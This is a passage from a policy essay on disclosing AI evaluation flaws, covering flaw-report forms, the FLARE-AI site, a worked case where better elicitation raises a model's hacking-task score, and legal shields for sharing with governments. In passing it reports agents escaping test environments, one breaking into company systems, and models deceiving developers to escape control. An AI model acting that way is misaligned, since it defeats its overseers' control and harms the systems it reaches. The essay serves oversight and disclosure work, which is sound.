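*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version of the procedure for AI. The paper has 34 authors from fields including law, software security and machine learning. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), had argued that AI needed its own disclosure process. Organisers tried one with hundreds of testers at DEF CON 32, a hackers' convention in 2024. Each tester received a statement of what the model was meant to do and filed reports backed by statistics. An independent panel dealt with disputes.

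Longpre and Appel describe a standard form called the AI Flaw Report. The finder enters the system, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, its frequency, the time of the test, the policies that the flaw violates and tags that help recipients decide what to deal with first. Some fields are optional, and the form fills in others automatically on submission.

The form comes with a checklist for evaluators. They should test only systems that the developer has opened to testing, avoid harming real users and protect people's privacy. They should then file the form and give the developer a chance to act before publishing. These rules resemble the rules of engagement in companies' own promises of protection, so a tester who follows them is already partway to qualifying.

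The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. Its staff would send each report to everyone involved in the repair, including suppliers of training data, developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. The public would see the report after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the staff would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests routing reports by subscription. In its example, Meta subscribes to reports tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency subscribes to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

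Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the centre as a public clearinghouse that would also record what developers did about each flaw. Longpre says in it that people who find flaws currently either email the developer and hear nothing more, or shame the developer on social media.

The centre would make it easier for a researcher to inform a government, because an agency would receive reports routinely and she would not have to single out a company. But a company that forbids her to tell third parties would have to name the centre as an exception. A centre that stored reports of hundreds of unrepaired flaws would also be an attractive target for thieves.

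### What has been built since

Nobody has yet opened a full coordination centre. The closest is FLARE-AI, a free reporting website released on 1 July 2026 by researchers led by teams at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and the company Hugging Face. They began by comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more.

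Users of FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site does not accept the report and shows which authorities to contact. Other users fill in six required fields and can fill in more, up to about 30. They can download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a suggested list. The site does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of theft.

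The site is still a demonstration and delivers reports to only a few organisations. CERT/CC is the most important of these so far. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go into VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs. CERT/CC's experts and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team then review them and, where warranted, contact the other companies affected. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard catalogue number for a security hole. The project has published no evidence that FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and its designers list both questions as future work.

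FLARE-AI fits findings about evaluation methods less well. The form has a field for the AI system with the flaw, so a researcher who has found a fault in a test must name the model she tested and explain the fault in the description. Statistics and the steps to reproduce a result are optional, although a finding about a method is worth little without them. The site also does not prepare reports in the formats that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require.

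In July 2026 the White House said it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share the security holes that advanced models find, as Claims Journal reported in *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The announcement concerned holes in other people's software, so a researcher who discovers that a model is better at finding such holes than a government believes would still need another channel.

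### A worked case

In this invented case, a national AI institute has a larger version of the earlier test for finding planted security holes, with 200 hidden programs. The institute's standard prompt is just a request for the faulty line, and one commercial model gets 24 of the 200 right. The institute has told ministers that the model finds about one hole in eight.

A university team borrows the programs under a confidentiality agreement. It lets the same model run each program, read the error messages and revise its work before giving a single final answer. The model now gets 82 right. The team had developed this set-up on 60 programs of its own, so it had not tuned the prompts to the institute's tasks.

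The two rates are 12 and 41 per cent. For a rate *p* from *n* tasks, the team uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for low rates than the simple standard error:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent.

The interval for the standard prompt runs from about 8 to 17 per cent, and the interval for the better set-up from 34 to 48. Because both were tested on the same tasks, the team can also compare the results task by task. The model solved 60 tasks only with the better set-up, 2 only with the standard prompt and 22 with both. The difference in success rates is 58/200, or 29 percentage points. Its standard error is √(60 + 2 − 58²/200)/200, or 3.4 points, which gives an interval from 22 to 36 points.

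A gap of that size cannot plausibly be due to chance in the choice of tasks. The team should still report 41 per cent as the model's score with this set-up, because someone else may get a higher score from the same model. The team then fills in a flaw report and adds a line for the test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | The team's names and a contact address |
| System | The commercial model, with its exact version and how the team reached it |
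| Test affected | The institute's code test, with its version number |
| Time of the runs | 4 to 8 January 2027 |
| Finding | The standard prompt understates the model's ability |
| Steps to reproduce | Both prompts, the tools, the time limits, the scorer and the numbers of the tasks solved |
| Frequency | 24 of 200 (8–17 per cent) against 82 of 200 (34–48 per cent), one run per task |
| Policy violated | None by the model |
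| Evidence | 400 transcripts, for the institute only |
| Tags | Cybersecurity; elicitation; may affect other models |
| Disclosure plan | Nothing public so far; full publication on 12 April 2027 |

The team has to leave session identifiers out of the developer's copy. FLARE-AI has an optional field for them because they let a company find the relevant conversations in its logs, but here they would lead the company's staff to the hidden programs. Those programs passed through the company's servers during the test, so before the first run the team should have obtained the company's written promise not to keep them or train on them.

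It then sends different versions to different people.

| Date | Recipient | What the team sends |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The institute | The full report and all transcripts |
| 12 January | The developer | The rates, model version and set-up, without tasks, transcripts or session identifiers |
| 19 January | The public | The name of the test, the date of the report and the publication date |
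| 11 February | Evaluators known to use similar prompts | The rates and the set-up, in confidence |
| 12 April | The public | The results, the method, newly written sample programs, a hash of the hidden tasks and the institute's reply |

The team sends the institute everything because the institute has to repair the test, but the team should first check that the transcripts are exempt from public-records laws. The team tells the developer about the finding on the same day. If the team's set-up had bypassed the model's guardrails, the finding would also have revealed a flaw in the developer's product, and the developer's disclosure rules would have applied.

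The notice of 19 January copies Project Zero's trial. It warns people who rely on the test that a challenge is coming, but omits the model's name and the direction of the error, which a trader or an attacker could use. The other evaluators wait until 11 February for the details so that the institute has 30 days to catch a mistake. They should not have to wait until April, because they may be understating other models in the same way.

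By April the institute should have had time to change its prompt, retest the model and correct what it told ministers. Publishing the team's set-up adds little danger because programmers already let models run code and read the errors. If the technique were new and much more powerful, the team could publish the rates but share the details only with vetted evaluators.

### When the plan goes wrong

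If the institute does not reply, the team should write to a second named official after a week and ask a coordinator for help after two. CERT/CC is one option, but it may decline a case, and might well decline one that involves no security hole in a product. The publication date should not change. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from the first report for everyone, so a company gains no time by ignoring its messages.

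An institute that does reply may keep asking for more time. The team could agree to one 30-day extension, to 12 May, if the institute gives a specific reason in writing, such as needing to retest a dozen other models. If the institute only disputes the finding, the team can publish the results on the original date with the institute's objections beside them, as CERT/CC does with companies.

None of this will help if the team has signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date, because publishing could then breach the contract. The EU's code of practice limits how long companies can delay publication, but it does not bind a government institute. The team therefore needs to agree on publication terms before it borrows the programs. The agreement could keep the tasks secret indefinitely but let the team publish overall scores and its own prompts 90 days after it reports them.

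If a student accidentally posts the 200 programs on a public website, the team should take them down and tell the institute the same day, including how long they were online. The team cannot know who copied the programs, so the institute should retire them. The team's result is still valid because it tested the model before the leak, but scores from models trained afterwards are suspect.

The institute can check the finding on a reserve set of programs it has never lent out. If the reserve has only 50 programs and the model solves 20 with the better set-up, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 28 to 54 per cent. That would confirm that the standard prompt's 12 per cent was far too low, but it would give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The institute could trace any future leak by giving each borrower a slightly different copy of the programs it lends.

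The institute may also fail to reproduce the result. Suppose it runs the team's set-up and the model solves only 50 of the 200, or 25 per cent. This is 16 points below the team's result, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The developer may have changed the model without changing its name, which users of a hosted service often cannot detect, or the institute may have set a shorter time limit. The two sides should exchange transcripts and run the same code on the same day. They can also ask the developer to make the January version available again.

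If the old version is gone, the team should publish both results and say it could not explain the difference. Even 25 per cent is about twice what the institute told ministers. If the joint run instead shows that the team's scorer counted wrong answers as right, the team should withdraw the report, tell everyone who received a copy and correct the public notice of 19 January.

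## Protecting information given to a government

The university team in the worked case sends a national AI institute its full report and 400 transcripts. The team then depends on officials to keep the material safe, and the law determines who else may see or use it. Someone in this position has five main fears. Each needs its own clause in a statute or agreement, because a promise to keep the transcripts from journalists, for instance, does not stop the institute from showing them to a regulator.

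| Fear | How it could come true | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit for sharing | The developer claims that the transcripts contained its confidential information | Nobody may sue over sharing that meets the stated conditions |
| Release to the public | A competitor requests the hidden tasks under a public-records law | The agency must withhold the material and has no discretion to release it |
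| Loss of a trade secret | A court holds that the owner gave up secrecy by showing the test to officials | Sharing waives no legal protection |
| Use against the sharer | A regulator fines an evaluator because her report mentions that an agent escaped | Officials may use the material only for listed purposes, which exclude enforcement against her |
| An antitrust claim | Customers sue rival companies that compared their test results | Exchange for a stated safety purpose does not violate antitrust law |

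### What general law already protects

Anyone may ask an American federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. One of its exemptions covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner both customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

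An AI company can meet that test easily, but a professor may not, because the material has to be commercial as well as private. In *Washington Research Project v. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare* (1974), a federal appeals court held that a non-commercial scientist's research design was not commercial information. The same 200 hidden programs could therefore be exempt from disclosure if a company wrote them and subject to disclosure if a university did.

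The agency could avoid this problem by never holding the material. Officials could watch the team run the test on the team's own machines and take away only the scores. This is enough for a demonstration, but an institute that has to repair its test needs the transcripts.

The law protects trade secrets only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a company that emails its test to an agency without a confidentiality undertaking may lose its rights. Federal officials commit a crime if they disclose a trade secret without legal authority, but prosecuting them would not make it secret again. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal someone else's trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, which a model's poor test score usually is not.

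### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a clause for each of the five fears, but it covers only a narrow class of information. Congress passed it to encourage companies to tell the government, and one another, about attacks on their computers. Sharing is voluntary, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) explains. To receive the Act's full protection, a person must meet four conditions:

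- The information is a cyber threat indicator, such as a security hole, a way of exploiting one or the address of an attacker's server, or else a defensive measure against such a threat.
- She shares it for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect a computer system or the information on it.
- She first removes personal details that she knows have nothing to do with the threat.
- If she sends it to the federal government electronically, she generally uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.

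In return, nobody can sue her for sharing it. Federal agencies must withhold it from public records requests, and state records laws do not apply to it. Sharing does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, and she can mark the material as proprietary. Governments may not use it to regulate anyone's lawful activities, though they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. Private parties do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators with each other. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the Act overrides conflicting state law, so a company does not have to check the rules of fifty states before it sends a warning.

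Because CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, a researcher who emails it directly would probably lose the Act's immunity from lawsuits but keep its other protections. The Act also doesn't override existing contracts, including terms of service, so it doesn't release a tester from a promise to a developer not to tell third parties about a flaw.

### Whether evaluators and their methods qualify

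Independent researchers count as private entities under the Act, which defines the term to include any person as well as companies and non-profits, but their information often does not qualify for protection.

The planted document in the file study exploits a security hole, so a description of it is probably a threat indicator. The loan study falls outside the Act because biased advice does not threaten computer security.

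The definition less clearly covers the university team's finding that a model can find many more planted holes than tests with the standard prompt suggest. The holes are in practice programs that nobody uses, and the finding describes what an attacker might do with a model. A lawyer could argue that this is an attribute of a threat, which the definition also covers, but the team would be unwise to rely on that argument. The statistics, scoring rules and hidden tasks that make up the rest of an evaluation method fit the definition even less well. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* likewise concludes that the Act, which focuses on traditional cybersecurity, does not cover the present risks of AI models.

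The February 2026 extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026), so the Act's definitions still date from 2015.

### How much people used it, and whether it is still in force

WilmerHale reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. These figures count what the government sent out, not what it received, and a single indicator can be as small as one internet address. The department's inspector general later found that the number passing through its automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022.

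The law firm Wiley Rein, which advises companies that rely on the Act, credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. Investigators passed what they learned to 80 other countries. The example cannot show how much companies would have shared without the Act.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until the government shutdown ended in November. The lapse was a rough test of whether the Act's protections matter. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) said the effect on sharing appeared limited. This is only weak evidence that the protections don't matter, because companies had good reason to expect a renewal. Congress did renew the Act retroactively in February 2026, after a second short lapse.

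The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, when the Act will lapse again unless Congress acts. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a long renewal. He chairs the responsible committee and wants changes to address free speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. In July, however, the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Another stopgap funding law could extend the Act briefly, but on 20 November Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the funding talks as deadlocked and a December shutdown as increasingly possible.

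If the Act lapses, it will still protect information shared before then, so a researcher whose qualifying report is ready should send it by 11 December. A lapse would also affect Gold Eagle, the White House's new Treasury-led clearinghouse for security holes that advanced models find. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

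### Antitrust and the exchange of tests

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. It matters when developers meet, perhaps with CAISI present, to compare how they test whether models can help with biological weapons. It rarely concerns a university team that sends a report to an institute.

The antitrust risk depends largely on what companies discuss. Swapping prompts and scoring rules carries little risk. If companies agree that nobody will release a model until it passes the shared test, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts condemn a bare agreement of that kind without weighing its benefits, and that a safety motive is unlikely to change that. Companies face less risk if they do research together but each chooses its own release dates. A 1984 federal law on joint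 research offers some protection, but Just Security points out that it requires a notification procedure that suits formal contracts better than a quick call between engineers.

Some evidence suggests that lawyers are holding such calls back. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, testified about distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. He said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to recognise it and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". But the forum's members would benefit from an exemption, and rivals have other reasons to keep quiet.

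Current and former American antitrust officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements from September 2026. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit genuine safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

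The two agencies could publish guidance, as they did in April 2014, when they stated that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. That would reassure companies about enforcement by the agencies but leave private plaintiffs free to sue. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint relies largely on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and on public replies from his rivals the same day. Nobody has shown that the claim has merit, but company lawyers who read it will be slower to approve meetings.

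### Representative Latta's amendment

In June 2026 Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed an exemption for AI modelled on the one in the 2015 Act. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would protect two kinds of conduct by "non-Federal entities", a term that includes companies, universities and individuals.

They could exchange information or help in good faith, only to deal with a listed AI security risk. Evaluating and testing count as dealing with it. They could also coordinate a delay in training or releasing a model, but only after giving the Attorney General and the FTC written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

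The list of risks covers:

- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these;
- theft or use of AI by a hostile country in a way that threatens national security;
- weaknesses that let outsiders steal, copy or corrupt a model, if the consequences are grave enough.

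A group of laboratories comparing tests of hacking skill would fit well. The loan study would not fit, and the file study usually would not either, because a leak of ordinary customers' files is not on the list.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company accused of an antitrust violation would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose. "Exclusively" allows an insubstantial amount of other use. A company that received a rival's test would also need internal controls to keep its product team from taking ideas from it. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal, and the government could ask a court to stop an exchange that was unreasonably anticompetitive.

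The disclosure exemption in the amendment is much narrower. It covers only notices of a planned delay and information the government derives from them. Officials would have to withhold these from the public, and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. The exemption would not protect a test that a researcher gave to CAISI, because her submission would not be a notice of delay.

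The amendment is not law. On 23 July, Latta and members of both parties introduced a revised version as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists it as S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. The bill keeps the burden of proof on the company. A court could also halt an exchange made in good faith if the exchange was reasonably likely to increase the risks it was meant to reduce. The bill will expire with the present Congress in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

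Contributors to Just Security make the strongest case for the bill. They developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the sponsors. They concede that the 2015 exemption may not have greatly changed what antitrust law allows, and say its main benefit was certainty. Certainty would probably also be the main benefit of an exemption for exchanging evaluation methods, which Kanter thinks is already legal. An exemption for coordinated delays would be a bigger change, because it would permit some agreements that courts now condemn. Congress could pass the exemption for exchanges without deciding whether to allow coordinated delays.

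The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft released in June, has no close counterpart, and its contents list shows no separate antitrust section. Section 301 would renew the 2015 Act, including its antitrust and disclosure exemptions, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* gives the new expiry date as fiscal 2035. The renewal would not change the legal position of most AI evaluations. The draft would also require developers to report safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk, and to submit the results of outside audits. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that these duties could put trade secrets at risk. In July the draft's six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, so the June text is no longer the current proposal.

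### Whether a state could authorise the exchange

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that AI companies may not have to wait for Congress, because state governments can let them coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law.

The argument has a sound basis in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not restrain a state acting as a government. Under a test the Court set out in 1980, private companies can share this immunity if the state clearly expresses a policy of replacing competition in the area and actively supervises what the companies do.

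The second condition is demanding. In *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?*, Gott (2025) argues that federal law overrides a California law that lets rideshare drivers bargain collectively with companies such as Uber, because California declared private coordination immune without regulating it. A federal appeals court struck down a similar Seattle ordinance in 2018. Gott's firm specialises in antitrust, and other lawyers may read the California law more generously. But a one-line state law declaring AI safety talks legal would clearly be open to the same objection.

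A state can probably authorise developers to exchange tests, but only by running much of the exchange itself. If California wanted developers to share tests for biological risks, a state office would have to approve the rules of the exchange, review what the companies actually agreed and have the power to change or veto it. The office would need staff who understood the tests, and it would end up holding many of them, so the state would also need a records exemption. The immunity would not cover a lawsuit over breach of contract. Congress could also override the state's law, as the June draft would have done to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

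### Research agreements with CAISI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders cannot see exactly what they protect.

The standard form for joint work with a federal laboratory is the cooperative research and development agreement, which Congress created in 1986 and whose terms are public. NIST used it in 2024 to bring more than 200 organisations into an AI consortium. Under the agreement, the laboratory may not disclose a partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can also withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been protected in this way had they come from the partner.

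The statute uses the same commercial standard as the Freedom of Information Act, so a university's hidden tasks may again be unprotected. An agency cannot solve this by promising secrecy, because a contract cannot override its legal duty to release records. A university might strengthen its position by licensing the test for a fee, which would make the test commercial. At the least, the agreement should oblige CAISI to warn the university of any records request and give it time to object. A 1987 executive order already requires such a warning for many kinds of business information.

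Other terms are negotiable. The agreement could name the officials who may see the tasks, bar CAISI from passing them to regulators or foreign partners without consent, and set a date for deleting them. It should also state when the university may publish. These terms should be in writing because the officials who agree to them may leave. According to Lau and colleagues, CAISI's director left in July after three months in the job.

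CAISI does not regulate anyone, which makes it easier to trust with bad news, but its parent, the Commerce Department, does. When the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, CAISI's director joined the talks about restoring access to them. A developer could reasonably wonder whether what it tells CAISI's testers might reach the people who decide on export controls.

### Safety reports in California

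Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Large developers must also send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Both the incident reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, in annual reports starting in 2027.

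The exemption is simple and does not depend on whether the material is commercial. But an ordinary evaluation result is not a critical safety incident. For example, the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but expressly excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A researcher who sends the office a finding about an evaluation method could not be sure that the exemption applied.

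SB 53 does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, and the state may pass incident reports to other agencies and to the federal government. Officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets, security and public safety before they pass a report on, but they are not required to withhold it. These terms suit reports that the law requires, but give less encouragement to researchers who have no obligation to report.

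### The aviation model

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no warning reached TWA's pilots.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report mistakes without fear of punishment. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million.

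A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude fills in a form with her name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone her with questions. They then return the strip to her, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it may still record a violation. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can show that:

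- she sent the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not suggest that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years.

This addresses the fear of punishment well. An AI evaluator whose agent escaped its test environment without doing damage is in much the same position as the pilot, and other evaluators could learn from her account. An agent that broke into a company's systems, as OpenAI's did, would be closer to an accident and should fall outside the waiver. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, and that system could adopt such terms.

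Anonymity is harder to provide for AI evaluators than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, but perhaps three groups in the world run a given test on an unreleased model, so removing an evaluator's name would not hide her identity from the developer. Pilots also report mainly on themselves, whereas an evaluator often reports on a company that may object. Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people did not report it.

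| Fear | 2015 Act | Federal research agreement | SB 53 incident report | Aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit for sharing | Barred if the sharer uses the right channel | No protection from outsiders | No general bar | No bar, but her name is removed |
| Public release | Agency must withhold | Withheld if commercial and confidential | Exempt from the state records law | Published without names |
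| Trade secrets | Sharing waives nothing | Protected by statute and contract | Officials must consider the risk before passing reports on | Seldom relevant |
| Use by regulators | Barred for lawful activities | Restricted only if the agreement says so | Allowed | Restricted, except for accidents and crimes |
| Antitrust claims | Exempt | No exemption | No exemption | Seldom relevant |

### Whether limits on regulators shelter companies

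A clause that stops regulators from using shared information can protect companies that do not deserve protection. Suppose a bank discovers in March that its chatbot leaks customers' files. It reports the flaw to a government clearinghouse but does not fix it. When customers complain to a regulator in June, the bank argues that the regulator cannot use the evidence because the bank had already reported the flaw. Companies with the most to hide would therefore gain the most from reporting everything.

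The wording of the 2015 Act creates another problem for third-party evaluators, because it bars governments from using an indicator to regulate the lawful activities of any non-federal entity, whoever supplied the indicator. A researcher who reports the bank's leak may therefore protect the bank. The word "lawful" limits this protection, but the regulator and the bank would argue over whether the bank's conduct was lawful before anyone could use the evidence.

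Supporters of these clauses answer that regulators lose nothing, because they would not have received the information without a promise of protection. This is true of a near miss that only the evaluator saw, but much less convincing for a failure that customers, journalists or outside testers would have found anyway.

Lawmakers can keep most of the incentive to share with a narrower clause that protects the person who shares but leaves regulators free to act against others. The clause would also let regulators use evidence from another source, even if the same facts appear in a protected report. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which protects information that companies volunteer about power grids and similar systems, already works this way. Under such a clause, the regulator in the bank's case could demand the chatbot's logs in June using its ordinary powers.

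The clause should also exclude reports that the law requires, since otherwise a developer could gain immunity by doing what it was already obliged to do. It should exclude deliberate violations and serious harm, as aviation's protections do. It would also help to end protection when a company leaves a reported flaw unrepaired for 90 days without good reason, so that it cannot report a flaw instead of fixing it. Regulators should remain free to study protected reports when they write general rules, as the 2015 Act allows for cybersecurity.

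Some companies would share less under these limits than under a complete bar. The aviation system suggests the loss may be tolerable, since pilots have kept reporting for fifty years even though the FAA can still pursue violations it learns about from other sources.

### The White House's unpublished framework

Information about testing also flows from governments to researchers, and in 2026 the White House withheld an important part of it. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government reviews of the most powerful new models and called for a framework to govern them. Companies would submit a model 30 days before release. In late July the White House sent a draft of the framework to the leading developers for comment, according to press reports summarised by Lau and colleagues. In August it declined to publish the resulting framework.

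Semafor makes the best case for secrecy. The reviews are meant partly to give the government a head start in learning what models can do in cyberattack and defence, which a state would normally keep secret. Hostile governments would also learn from a published test which skills worry American officials, and its tasks could leak into the training data of later models. But Semafor doubts there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

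The objection to keeping methods secret is that outsiders cannot check them. Semafor notes that governments do not approve medicines or test cars in secret, and that reviewing AI in secret gives the public little reason to trust the reviewers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the national security risks are real and that governments will take more control of the technology. But he worries that each such decision further concentrates information and power, and he wants security measures that spread some of that power more widely.

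The secrecy also excludes the wrong people. University researchers and non-profit evaluators, who have no model to sell, have not seen the framework, while developers have seen at least a draft even though they have the strongest reason to tune a model to the government's tests.

The security reasons for secrecy apply mostly to the tasks and the more dangerous elicitation techniques. The White House could keep those secret and publish the rest: which risks it tests for, how many attempts a model gets, how long each attempt may take, how the testers calculate uncertainty and what happens after a bad result. A few outside experts with security clearance could rerun a sample of the tests and publish a short opinion on whether the method is sound. CAISI's public draft guidance on automated testing shows that officials can discuss much of this openly.

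In the worked case, the university team could discover the institute's mistake only because the institute had lent it the programs. If the White House's reviewers also used a prompt that was too weak, no outside researcher could discover the mistake that way. The developers might notice, but they would have little reason to complain that the government had underestimated how dangerous their models were.

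## Exchanging evaluation methods across borders

The waivers and secrecy clauses in American law bind American officials. Evaluators who want to compare methods with colleagues abroad must also consider export controls, which can apply to conversations as well as shipments of goods.

Suppose that the university team in the worked case is American. One of its doctoral students is a Chinese citizen on a student visa, it works with a tester at UK AISI, and a workshop in Beijing has invited it to speak. The team would like to discuss four items with these people:

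- a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that it has posted online;
- a second set of 200 hacking tasks that it wrote and keeps hidden;
- the set-up that raised a model's score from 12 to 41 per cent;
- the scores of a model that its developer has not yet released.

### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A person releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by passing it on in speech or writing, so a telephone call can be an export.

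A meeting in the team's own laboratory can also be an export, because US export regulations treat a release to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A student on a visa counts as a foreign person, but American citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status do not.

Many exports need no licence. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and whether an item on it needs a licence depends on the destination. Most other technology is classed as EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence. But the department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send most of them anything the regulations cover, however harmless. Since early 2025 the Entity List has included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading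 research institute, and the developer Zhipu AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that Zhipu signed the safety pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024.

A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The department can also impose civil penalties on people who did not know they were breaking the rules.

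Two exclusions take much academic work out of the regulations. One covers published information, which is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The other covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely in the field, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Under the second exclusion, the team can discuss its results with the Chinese student before publication, as long as it intends to publish them. If the team later decides to withhold some results, the exclusion no longer covers those results. It also doesn't cover controlled information that someone else gives the team for the research.

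A narrower exemption covers drafting technical standards. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the Biden administration created it so that American companies could work with Chinese organisations in standards bodies. It applies to less sensitive technology, and only if the participants intend to publish the resulting standard. Engineers drafting an evaluation protocol in such a body could share it with an organisation on the Entity List without a licence.

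Other laws can restrict an exchange that these rules allow. An American may need a licence to assist certain foreign weapons or military intelligence work, even if everything she shares is public. Britain and the European Union have their own export controls. These exempt "basic scientific research" but not work aimed mainly at a practical goal, so a method for testing commercial chatbots might not qualify. The colleague in Beijing also has to check Chinese law, because China added several AI techniques to its list of restricted technology exports in 2020.

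### The four items under the American rules

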